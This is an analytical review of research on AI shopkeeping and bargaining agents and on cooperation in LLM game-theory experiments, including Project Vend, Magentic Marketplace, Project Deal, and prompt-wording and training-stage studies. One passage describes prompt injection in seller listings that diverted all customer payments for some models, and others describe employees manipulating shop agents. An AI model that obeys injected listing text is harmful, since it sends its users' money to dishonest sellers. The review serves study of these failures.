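The auditor can then check whether the agent changes its behavior after a loss. If it granted nine of ten discount requests before a loss-making week and eight of ten afterwards, it has hardly adjusted. This is evidence of passivity only if the agent could see that it had lost money, so the log should record which cost and sales figures the agent had when it answered each message.

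### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports on a second phase with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item in stock. It also had a customer-records system, a web browser and a way to collect payment before ordering. It still had no special training as a shopkeeper, and it had no new defences against manipulation. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare.

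Anthropic reported that one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates became more realistic. Looking up a cost does not reduce a model's tendency to please customers, so the improvement suggests that missing information caused a good part of the earlier losses.

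Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour Cash rejected over a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers and approved about eight times as many.

These percentages alone do not show whether the shop conceded less overall. Suppose it had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 20 refunds of $10, costing $400 in total. After the same percentage changes, it would give 20 discounts and 60 refunds, costing $640. To compare the totals, an auditor has to add up the value of all concessions, leaving out refunds the shop owed, such as those for goods that never arrived.

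Anthropic concedes that the business may have started making money despite its AI chief executive. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so a second copy of a model may not be a reliable check on the first.

Employees kept finding ways to mislead both agents. During a vote on the chief executive's name, one employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted the same way. Claudius then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the new chief executive. Separately, the two agents were ready to set the price of 400 pounds of onions months in advance, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. Claudius was gullible in the first case and the agents didn't know the law in the second, but neither case involved giving way repeatedly to someone who gave nothing back.

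Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the shopkeeper in their newsroom, where they found ways to get free goods. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the agent there as quickly manipulated.

Anthropic suspects that many of the remaining problems came from training the models to be helpful. The trial cannot test this, because it had no control group and the model, instructions, tools and management all changed. The customers also behaved differently, since employees had begun to tire of pressing for deals. A better test would run several copies of the shop with the same stock and scripted customers, changing one thing at a time. If an agent that could see its costs and earlier deals still gave in as often as one that couldn't, missing information would be a poor explanation.

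### A shop with rent and staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a real shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave $100,000 to Luna, a Claude-based agent that also manages two employees.

The shop's losses are weak evidence of exploitation. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a Bloomberg report, reports an early loss of about $13,000 and Luna's estimate that the shop needs about $500 a day to break even. Rent is about $250 a day, so the shop can lose money without any customer taking advantage of it. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) also describes the shop as loss-making, but its employees as content.

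*An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten a policy it had written and needed a reminder before it acted. From the shift record alone, the delay would look like extreme leniency. A tester could separate forgetting from leniency by putting the policy in the prompt at every decision.

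### First offers and dishonest sellers

Simulated markets let researchers repeat the same purchase with different models. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built one at Microsoft in which assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, all of them invented. An assistant agent searches for businesses, asks about prices and amenities, receives offers and pays for one. Its success depends on the customer's gain:

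customer's gain = value × fit − price

Value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. When the average price is $20, an $18 meal that meets every requirement gives a gain of $22. A $16 meal without the outdoor seating the customer asked for gives a loss of $16.

Several models came close to the best possible total gain for customers when the search supplied the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary text search, increasing the number of results from three to one hundred reduced the total gain by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 4.3% for GPT-4o. These losses occurred because the agents chose badly among honest sellers.

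In further tests, the researchers recorded which offer the agents accepted and how they responded to dishonest business descriptions. Some descriptions contained fake awards, invented reviews or false warnings about competitors. Others used prompt injection, text written to look like instructions from the system's operator. The table combines the paper's findings with the first-offer rates in *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft's own summary.

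| Model | Accepted the first offer | Response to dishonest descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | Almost no effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | Mostly resistant, but weaker against the strongest prompt injection |
| GPT-4o | 100% | Prompt injection diverted all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80% | Prompt injection diverted all payments; fake awards and reviews also worked |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | Prompt injection diverted all payments; fake awards and reviews also worked |

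(The text of Microsoft's summary names Sonnet 4 as the resistant model, but its chart and the paper name Sonnet 4.5. The two sources also disagree about GPT-4.1, which the paper calls resistant and a caption in the summary calls much more vulnerable than Gemini.)

Bansal and colleagues conclude that responding quickly gives a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over offering better quality, but their test does not clearly support this. A companion test on search order used three identical businesses, and if the offers in the response-speed test were identical too, an agent that took the first one cost its customer nothing. The sample also seems small, since all the percentages in the table are consistent with fifteen choices per model. A test in which later offers were better would show how much customers lose when agents accept the first offer. For example, an agent that accepts a price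 of $22 when the next offer would have been $15 loses its customer $7.

The dishonest descriptions redirected customers' money, but for different reasons. An agent that obeys a prompt injection has mistaken a seller's text for an instruction from someone with authority over the agent, which is a security failure. An agent that believes a fake award is real may have had no way to check. Neither case shows passive compliance, because the agents did not learn from earlier purchases, and the experiment could not test whether they would return to a seller that had cheated them.

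Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation in this market, but it was also one of the two models used in the second phase of Project Vend. A fixed piece of text in a listing may be much easier to resist than people who can try one approach after another for months.

### Real goods and random assignment

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial with real goods and a comparison group. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude in interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend and bargained on Slack with no human intervention. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. One of the Opus-only runs produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees exchanged the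 goods from that run.

People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this wider gap is not adjusted for which items were sold. The same-item figures cover only completed deals, so they may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding good opportunities.

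Haiku's lower prices do not prove that it gave in more easily. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after competing buyers bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35 after a buyer talked it down. The difference in asking prices therefore accounts for $20 of the $30 gap, and Haiku's concession for only $5. Haiku 4.5 also forgave only about 5% of defections in Affonso's repeated games, so a model can retaliate reliably and still sell too cheaply.

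The choice of model mattered more than whether an agent was told to bargain aggressively. That instruction made no statistically significant difference to an agent's chance of selling, or to its prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set in their interviews.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. An auditor who relied on customer satisfaction would have missed the difference between the agents' deals, which was detectable only because agents had traded the same items in parallel markets.

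## How the wording of a game changes cooperation

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, researchers can change the wording of the prompt while keeping the incentives the same. This isolates one possible reason an agent concedes, which is hard to do in shops and markets because too many things change at once. A player that responded only to incentives would play the same way whatever the moves were called. If a model's cooperation rate changes when the moves are renamed, the original rate depended partly on the wording.

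Models differ in how much wording affects them. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 was highly sensitive to the story around a game, such as a diplomatic relation or a casual friendship, and reasoned poorly about the game's structure. Llama 2 and GPT-4 reasoned better. In Akata and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 still refused to forgive a single defection under most changes of name and story.

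### From Cooperate and Defect to Circle and Square

The most detailed test of wording comes from Lekeas and Stamatopoulos in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*. They had four instruction-tuned models play 50-round games against copies of themselves. The prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, listed the standard payoffs, and told each model to maximise its own total payoff. It also stated that mutual defection is the equilibrium but that both players do better if they cooperate. Under "direct" prompting, the model had to answer with a single word.

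Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of all ten runs, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B cooperated in about 2% of rounds. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt step by step. The table shows one player's average cooperation rate at each step.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
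| Without the statement about equilibrium | 3% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| Without the game's name | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without the name, payoffs rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Moves renamed Circle and Square | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The prompt said that defection was the equilibrium and that mutual cooperation was better. Removing this statement made little difference, so it alone does not explain why the larger models cooperated or why the small one defected.

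Removing the game's name did not affect the larger models either, so their play did not depend on recognising a famous game. But the small model, Llama 8B, defected reliably only when the prompt named the Prisoner's Dilemma, although it had seemed the most strategic of the four.

The next step doubled every payoff and added 1, which turned 5, 3, 1 and 0 into 11, 7, 3 and 1. This leaves each player's best reply unchanged but removes the familiar numbers. The larger models still cooperated almost all the time, and only renaming the moves ended this.

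Without the word "Cooperate", the models cooperated in 36% to 52% of rounds, which is close to random choice rather than steady defection. The rates varied widely between runs, and each model had only three to five runs. These averages come from sampling, in which a model sometimes picks a less likely word. When the models always picked the most likely word instead, Qwen 72B cooperated in every round, even with the labels Circle and Square, while Qwen 32B cooperated in only 8%.

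The larger models' constant cooperation also depended on answering immediately. To summarise both players' behaviour, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos measure how far play is from mutual defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, their measure works out as:

distance = √(2*a*² + 2*b*²)

*a* and *b* are the two players' cooperation rates, so the distance is 0 if both always defect and 2 if both always cooperate. With the original labels, the distance fell from 2 to 0.00 for Llama 70B, 0.44 for Qwen 32B and 0.29 for Qwen 72B when the models reasoned step by step before answering. If both copies cooperated equally often, these distances correspond to cooperation rates of 0%, 22% and about 15%. This result makes it more likely that answer format explains part of the gap between reasoning and instruction-tuned models in the SODE tests.

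### Random games with neutral names

The effect of the labels Circle and Square might have been specific to one game, so Lekeas and Stamatopoulos generated 48 games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Six were social dilemmas, in which both players do better by cooperating but each has an incentive to defect. The three models that had always cooperated in the named game now cooperated in 0% to 39% of rounds, and Qwen 72B never cooperated in more than 1%.

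These rates seem to describe only one player in each pair. In the dilemma where Llama 70B cooperated 39% of the time, the distance was 1.12, which implies that the other copy cooperated in about 69% of rounds. Neutral labels therefore ended the constant cooperation, but the pair still cooperated more than 39% of the time overall.

The random payoffs also changed the incentives. In that dilemma, mutual cooperation gives the players 6 and 7 points and mutual defection gives them 5 and 6, so they have little to gain by cooperating. But weak incentives cannot explain all the results. In another dilemma, the players get 7 points each for mutual cooperation and 5 and 1 for mutual defection, and defecting against a cooperator gains at most 2 extra points. The larger models' listed cooperation rates there were still only 0% to 8%.

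Neutral names did not reveal hidden strategic skill either. Qwen 72B's play came close to an equilibrium in 42% of the 48 games, and Llama 70B's in none. A model could also keep losing without cooperating at all. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if both show the same side of a coin, and the other wins if the sides differ. When two copies of Llama 70B always chose the most likely word, they alternated heads and tails in step, so the first copy won all 50 rounds. The second could have won a round by breaking the pattern but never did. Qwen 72B did the same. A tester who counted only lost points might mistake this for excessive cooperation.

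### Reading the choice layer by layer

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also looked inside Llama 8B for the source of the cooperative answers. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in this case. At each position in the text, it holds a long list of numbers that each layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for each possible next word.

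A technique called the logit lens converts the list of numbers after each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The researchers compared the probabilities of two words, Cooperate and Defect, and averaged the results over 50 prompts with an invented history in which both players had kept defecting.

Llama 8B favoured Defect through the first 24 layers. The probability of Cooperate then climbed to 95% in the second-to-last layer and fell to 39% in the last. The paper calls the late climb a "cooperative override". It appeared in all four versions of the prompt that used the words Cooperate and Defect, but not when Circle and Square replaced them.

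The lens was less successful at predicting how models play. In Llama 70B and Qwen 72B, the probability of cooperating showed the same late climb but ended at 82% and 59%. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that these final figures rank the models in the same order as their play with step-by-step reasoning. Their results contradict this for Llama 70B, which had the highest final probability but defected almost constantly when it reasoned. The paper describes Llama 70B's distance of 0.00 as full cooperation, although it means mutual defection.

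Llama 8B's lens results also don't match its play. When the model always chose the most likely word, removing the game's name raised its cooperation from 2% to 100%, while the lens curve stayed nearly the same. The lens results show that the wording affects the model's late layers, but they don't show how the model will play a match.

### Clamping one direction

A pattern that accompanies a choice need not cause it. To test for a causal effect, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used clamping, which fixes one feature of the model's internal state and lets the rest of the computation continue. They first found a direction, *v*, by subtracting the average internal state for one set of prompts from the average for a contrasting set. After layer 22, they changed the state *h* at the final position of the text:

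new *h* = *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v* + *cv*

The term *h*·*v* measures how far the state points along *v*. The formula replaces that part with a fixed amount, *c*. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the researchers measure the probability of Cooperate. As they raised *c* from −30 to +30 in twenty settings, this probability rose at every step, from 0% to 92.5%, and the model's text remained fluent.

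This is good evidence that the direction can control the choice, but weaker evidence that it is a special "cooperation direction". When the researchers repeated the extraction on three new sets of prompts, the new directions closely matched one another but were almost at right angles to the original. Clamping along the new directions was much less effective, and at *c* = +30 the probability of Cooperate was between 8% and 51%.

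The paper also tested three random directions and describes their effects as erratic, but two of them moved the probability by 68 and 82 percentage points between the lowest and highest settings of *c*. They moved it the opposite way from the original direction, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The paper gives only the endpoints for these directions, so they may not have moved the probability as smoothly as the original direction did.

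Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that they clamped only the 8B model and that the prompts for these internal tests lacked the chat formatting used in the matches. The original direction also had mixed effects in other games. Adding it to the model's internal state had a graded effect in Stag Hunt, a coordination game, but no reliable effect in Matching Pennies.

### The same reading before instruction tuning

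Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found that the base version of Llama 8B tended to cooperate more strongly than the instruction-tuned version. In the base model, the probability of Cooperate passed 60% by layer 13 and reached about 99% near the end, with no fall in the last layer. They conclude that instruction tuning restrained a tendency the model already had, and suggest that this tendency came from the mostly cooperative tone of human writing.

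This is modest evidence against attributing cooperation to instruction tuning. The check covered one pair of models and used an older procedure in which the researchers had not fixed the randomly generated prompts in advance. More importantly, the base model never played a match. Comparing how models play at several stages of training would be a stronger test.

### What the large models did against a defector

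The three large models cooperated in every round with copies of themselves and with one another. But when Lekeas and Stamatopoulos paired each of them with Llama 8B, which almost always defected in the named game, every match ended in mutual defection.

The average distance in these matches was between 0.07 and 0.09, so the larger model cooperated in at most about three of the 50 rounds. Against a player that cooperates three times and then always defects, a constant defector earns about 1.2 points a round, compared with 3 from mutual cooperation. The larger models therefore retaliated and made constant defection unprofitable.

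This is strong evidence against inferring passive compliance from self-play. Neither copy defects first, so neither has to retaliate, as with two tit-for-tat players. The prompt's wording could make these models cooperate with a willing partner without making them accept losses from a hostile one.

The matches with Llama 8B test resistance to an opponent that defects almost constantly. They do not show how the larger models would respond to occasional betrayal or to an extortioner.

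### Wording effects grow when models play each other

Self-play can also exaggerate the effect of wording. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested four newer models in ten-round games, giving each model the same strategic persona in different formats. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with a plain version of the persona and 23.0% with a more descriptive one.

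The same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against four fixed programs, compared with 75 when it played itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also more sensitive when playing themselves, while DeepSeek V3.2 was slightly less sensitive. The effect is probably larger in self-play because a wording change that makes one copy defect also gives the other a reason to retaliate. This feedback can't occur against programs that cooperate at a set rate, such as one that always defects.

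Changing how the prompt framed the game, for example in moral terms or as a matter of risk, affected cooperation less than the persona did. Framing shifted cooperation by up to 19.3 points for GPT-5.2, 8.8 for DeepSeek and 3.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The 9-point shift for Gemini was not statistically significant. Although Claude responded little to framing, changing the persona format shifted its cooperation by up to 77.7 points.

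### Larger stakes and other languages

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) tested whether the size of the stakes affects play. They multiplied every payoff by 0.1, 1 or 10, which leaves the best move in each situation unchanged. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round games in five languages. The prompts gave half of the agents a cooperative personality and half a selfish one.

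The researchers trained a classifier to match each player's moves to one of four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Across the three models, the share of "always defect" fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. Evolutionary theory predicted a rise to about 97%.

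That prediction comes from a simulated population in which players copy strategies that earn more. Larger payoffs widen the differences in earnings, so players copy the higher earners more readily. Scaling the payoffs does not change the best reply to any opponent, so the prediction is not a standard for how one model should play.

The models' response to the stakes was also fairly weak. Huynh and colleagues report an association of 0.165 between stakes and strategy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but elsewhere give 0.065 for the same models. In a follow-up with three small open models, cooperation was highest when the payoffs were multiplied by 1 or 10, and in some cases fell at 100 and 1,000.

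The models may have defected at low stakes partly because they misread the payoffs. These were penalties, with 2 each for mutual cooperation and 6 each for mutual defection, so lower numbers were better. In an earlier version of the experiment, described in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) suspected that Claude 3.5 Haiku was maximising its penalties when it played in Vietnamese at the lowest stakes. A model that mistook penalties for rewards would see 6 each as the better joint result, so it would defect when trying to cooperate.

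*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told models how similar the other player was to them. Adding 3 or 7 points whenever the other player cooperated, or replacing the payoff numbers with a ranking of outcomes, left cooperation largely unchanged. But describing the players by their differences instead of their similarities made the models cooperate less.

Language also had an effect in the stakes experiment, but the languages did not always rank in the same order. Among the small open models, constant defection was most common in Arabic, at 34%, and least common in Vietnamese, at 10%. In a separate set of games with four larger models, defection was almost as common in Vietnamese (39%) as in Arabic (41%). A tester should therefore use the same language as the model's users, since results in English may not carry over.

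The strategy labels are poor evidence of passive compliance. About 29% of the labels for GPT-4o, Claude and Mistral were "always cooperate". But a player that cooperates throughout with a cooperative partner fits three of the four strategies, and the researchers counted such cases towards all three. Some players labelled "always cooperate" might have retaliated if their partner had defected.

### A checklist for wording

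Before attributing a cooperation rate to a model, a tester should repeat the matches with these changes:

1. Give the moves neutral names, and try several pairs. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses Blue and Yellow, while *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* draws from six pairs of letters, such as J and F.
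2. Leave out the game's name and any statement about its equilibrium. Llama 8B's results show that a name can cause defection as well as cooperation.
3. Rescale the payoffs without changing the best replies. Present them as rewards, and check that the model can state what each pair of moves pays.
4. List the options in both orders, and swap which label means cooperation. Make these changes between matches, so that a label keeps its meaning throughout the history the model sees. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) always lists A before B and acknowledges that the effect of this order is unresolved.
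5. Add a partner that always defects, and use it with every version of the prompt.

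## Cooperation before and after instruction tuning

Changing a prompt's wording can change how often a model cooperates, but it can't show where the tendency came from. Researchers often trace it to training. Jeong's (2026) *M-CARE*, a framework for describing behavioural problems in AI models, gives cooperation learned from helpfulness training as an example of a model's default tendencies. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* cites earlier work that attributed GPT-4's cooperation to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Affonso likewise attributed the differences between developers' models to how the developers trained them.

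"Instruction tuning makes models too cooperative" combines the claim that tuned models cooperate more in general with the claim that they respond less when somebody exploits them. Only the second claim concerns passive compliance.

Comparing one company's chatbot with another's doesn't test either claim, because the two also differ in size, data and base model. A better test compares checkpoints of a single model, the versions its developer saves at successive stages of training. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos compared two stages of Llama 3 8B, but they did not have the base model play any matches.

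### Seven lineages at three stages

*Coopshift* tests the first claim in seven lineages of open models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. It compares each lineage's base model with its supervised fine-tuned version and a later version optimised for preferences or rewards, which the paper calls "Aligned".

Two to five copies of a checkpoint play each other for 200 rounds. The prompt gives the probability of another round as 99% and tells them to maximise their long-run payoff. They can see up to two past rounds in one condition and up to forty in the other. In both, they write a short rationale before each move.

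Six of the seven games offer a choice between a cooperative and an uncooperative move. In the donation game, each of three players starts the round with 2 points and can give up points to benefit the other two. Suppose a donor gives up 0.6 points and each of the others receives 0.72. Everyone ends with 2.84 if all three donate and 2 if nobody does. A player who keeps the points while the other two donate ends with 3.44, and a lone donor ends with 1.4.

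With forty visible rounds, both later stages cooperated less on average than the base models in all six of these games. In the donation game at its most favourable payoffs, the base models cooperated 54% of the time on average, compared with 16% after fine-tuning and 12% for the Aligned versions. These averages contradict the first claim, but the lineages differed widely. The table shows the percentage of cooperative moves in the donation game and in a public-goods game, where each point a player contributes returns 0.8 points to every player.

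| Lineage | Donation: base | Fine-tuned | Aligned | Public goods: base | Fine-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 99.7 | 7.8 | 3.4 | 99.8 | 40.7 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 95.9 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 98.6 | 35.6 | 3.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 91.4 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 98.5 | 50.6 | 45.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 47.1 | 31.6 | 19.0 | 47.9 | 56.8 | 90.6 |
| InternLM2 7B | 43.0 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 54.4 |
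| OLMo 3 7B | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 8.5 | 16.1 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 16.8 | 63.9 | 50.7 |

The first three lineages account for most of the fall in donations. In the other four, the average fell from 23% in the base models to 19% after fine-tuning and 16% in the Aligned versions. In the public-goods game, post-training raised cooperation in three of the seven lineages, and the Aligned version of Zephyr contributed almost twice as often as its base model.

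The top three base models also donated regardless of the payoffs, doing so at least 92% of the time even when a donation cost nearly as much as it gave the other two players combined. This looks more like a fixed habit than generosity, and the choices of SmolLM2's base model may hint at what the habit is. It cooperated more than 99% of the time in all five symmetric two-choice games, but made almost the lowest possible claims in the Traveler's Dilemma, where low claims are the uncooperative choice.

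A model that always picked the first option would behave like this if the prompts listed cooperation first in the two-choice games and the lowest claim first in the Traveler's Dilemma. *The Memory Curse*, whose framework *Coopshift* partly reuses, numbered its options in a way that fits this order, with contributing to the public pool as option 0 and the highest claim as option 3. Reversing the options would show whether the base models were choosing them for their position or their content.

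The base models of Zephyr and InternLM2 donated at close to the 50% expected from random choice, and their rates barely changed with the payoffs. OLMo's and Nemotron's base models seem to have followed the incentives more closely. Both cooperated in at least 89% of moves in a game where joining a project benefits a player if enough others join, but they hardly ever donated. The low donation rates in these two lineages therefore predate instruction tuning.

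Post-training also made the models somewhat more sensitive to incentives. As the return on contributions to the public pool fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the fitted cooperation rate fell by about 3 percentage points in the base models and about 10 in both later stages.

The later checkpoints scored lower because they cooperated less. With the payoffs in the donation example, a fall in cooperation from 54% to 12% lowers each player's average from about 2.5 to 2.1 points. All the players were copies of the same model, so the loss was value they failed to create rather than points an exploiter took.

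### Longer histories

Across the six two-choice games, showing the models forty past rounds instead of two lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 in the fine-tuned versions and 10.9 in the Aligned versions. Cooperation fell in only two of the base models, but in all seven lineages at both later stages.

*The Memory Curse* named this effect and found it in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation by the OpenAI model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 92.1% when it could see two past rounds to 20.6% when it could see eighty. Replacing the real history with an equally long record of cooperation made the models cooperate much more, so length alone did not explain the decline. The decline was often smaller when models answered without reasoning first.

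A long visible history can prevent players from returning to cooperation after a defection. Suppose two players cooperate as long as they see no defection, and otherwise cooperate or defect with equal probability. If they see only the last two rounds, both must happen to cooperate twice in a row to clear a defection, which has a probability of 1/16 on any given attempt. If they see the last forty, both must cooperate forty times in a row, which will practically never happen. These players respond to defection too strongly to recover from it, which is nearly the opposite of passive compliance.

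The evidence that training strengthens this effect is suggestive but thin. Most of the increase appears at the fine-tuning stage, where the decline averages 6.9 percentage points more than in the base models. The 95% interval for this difference, estimated from the spread across seven lineages, is about 0.2 to 13.7 points, so it barely excludes zero. The further change from the fine-tuned to the Aligned versions is 2.8 points, with an interval that includes zero.

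Some base models also picked the same option every time, regardless of history, so they had no decline in cooperation that fine-tuning could strengthen. Cooperation did fall in two base models, and fine-tuning increased the decline from 6.0 to 10.9 points in Nemotron but reduced it from 7.6 to 2.3 points in InternLM2.

Fine-tuning can also raise cooperation if the examples favour it. *The Memory Curse* fine-tuned Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits in the public-goods game, 98% of which ended in cooperation. With eighty rounds visible, the model's cooperation then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games tested. The researchers chose the examples for their reasoning, not their final move, but the two nearly always went together, so the model may have learned either the reasoning or the move.

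### Seven stages of one lineage

*Coopshift* also follows Nemotron-Cascade through four later stages of reinforcement learning (RL), each with a different kind of reward. The table gives average cooperation rates in the six two-choice games, with payoffs that differ slightly from those in the main comparison.

| Checkpoint | Played once | Two visible rounds | Forty visible rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
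| Base | 57.8% | 60.9% | 54.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.0% | 56.4% | 45.8% |
| RL from human feedback | 50.6% | 58.6% | 38.7% |
| RL for following instructions | 66.1% | 67.6% | 55.9% |
| RL for mathematics | 63.4% | 69.1% | 57.5% |
| RL for coding | 59.9% | 63.1% | 55.5% |
| RL for software engineering | 60.4% | 64.7% | 54.3% |

The main comparison stops at the third row, where post-training seems to have reduced long-history cooperation by 16 percentage points. By the last row, the rate returns to the base model's level. The largest rise came from the stage that rewarded the model for obeying explicit constraints on its responses. Claims about "instruction tuning" therefore need to be tied to a specific checkpoint.

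That same stage made the model less sensitive to payoffs. In the five symmetric games, worse incentives reduced cooperation by 12.6 percentage points before this stage and by 0.8 points after it. A model that cooperates more and responds less to payoffs may be easier to exploit, though the experiment did not test this. The sensitivity had returned by the coding stage.

The comparison between stages also depends on whether the game is repeated. In a game where one volunteer gives up some of its own payoff to benefit the whole group, the Aligned versions volunteered 2.7 percentage points more often than the fine-tuned ones when they played once, but 7.3 points less often in repeated play with forty visible rounds. The difference shifted in this direction in all seven lineages. In the public-goods game, it fell from +8.6 points in single play to −0.8 in repeated play, but the lineages varied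 widely.

### Decisions from the same record

In self-play, each checkpoint responds to a history it helped create, so different checkpoints can face different histories. To remove this difference, the researchers gave all the checkpoints the same scripted records and asked each for one decision. In one record, only the checkpoint's own player had cooperated. In another, everyone had cooperated for twenty rounds, after which only that player kept cooperating. Because the player is exploited in both records, comparing the decisions would directly test whether training changes the response to exploitation.

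The paper reports only averages over all 22 history conditions, which include friendly records and no record at all. A tester with the underlying data could subtract each checkpoint's cooperation rate after the exploitative record from its rate after the fully cooperative one. The difference would be a version of the conditional cooperation drop for a whole record.

In the scripted tests, models across all three stages donated in 61% of decisions when the prompt called the round final and 64% when it said another round was likely. The two later stages must have averaged at least 41%, even if the base models donated every time, compared with 16% or less in self-play. Their low rates in self-play were therefore probably due in large part to the records they created for one another, although the scripted tests also differed in asking for an answer without a rationale.

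A second test used records of real public-goods games between fine-tuned or Aligned models. When another round was likely, showing the record reduced contributions from 58% to 42% in the fine-tuned models and from 63% to 41% in the Aligned ones. Contributions also fell when the round was final, by 16 percentage points in the fine-tuned models and 12 in the Aligned ones.

Models from both stages responded to what had happened, which is evidence against passivity. But the records also contained the deciding player's own moves, so a model that copied its earlier defections would show the same fall in cooperation. Hiding a record also shortened the prompt, which could also have affected the result. The test didn't include the base models, so it can't show whether post-training strengthened or weakened the response.

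### Low cooperation without retaliation

A low cooperation rate in self-play does not show that a model retaliates. Suppose two models each cooperate in 12% of self-play rounds. The first cooperates at random, whatever its opponent does, while the second cooperates until someone defects and then defects for the rest of the match. Against a constant defector in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the first model averages 0.88 points a round throughout, and the defector averages 1.48. The second model loses a point by cooperating in the first round, then holds the defector to 1 point a round by defecting. Only the second model responds to exploitation, and the first loses little because it rarely cooperates.

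*Coopshift* therefore gives good reason to reject the idea that post-training always makes small open models more cooperative. It does not test whether post-training makes them more passive, since no opponent in its repeated games was trying to exploit them. The base models cooperated more on average, but that does not make them a useful standard of cooperation, since several may not have been following the game. The researchers point out that the base models also had to give a rationale before choosing, and that some responded to the game's history. This is a fair defence of OLMo and Nemotron, but a weaker one of SmolLM2.

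### Predicting what people do

Post-training may also change how well a model anticipates retaliation. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared how well 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in repeated games. The games involved bargaining, persuasion and price negotiation, along with two simple matrix games, one of them the Prisoner's Dilemma.

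They gave the model the rules, the person's role and the exchange up to the decision, followed by an unfinished answer. They then measured the probability the model gave each possible next word, such as "accept" or "reject", and calculated how closely these probabilities correlated with people's decisions.

| Setting | Comparisons won by base model | Won by post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
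| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

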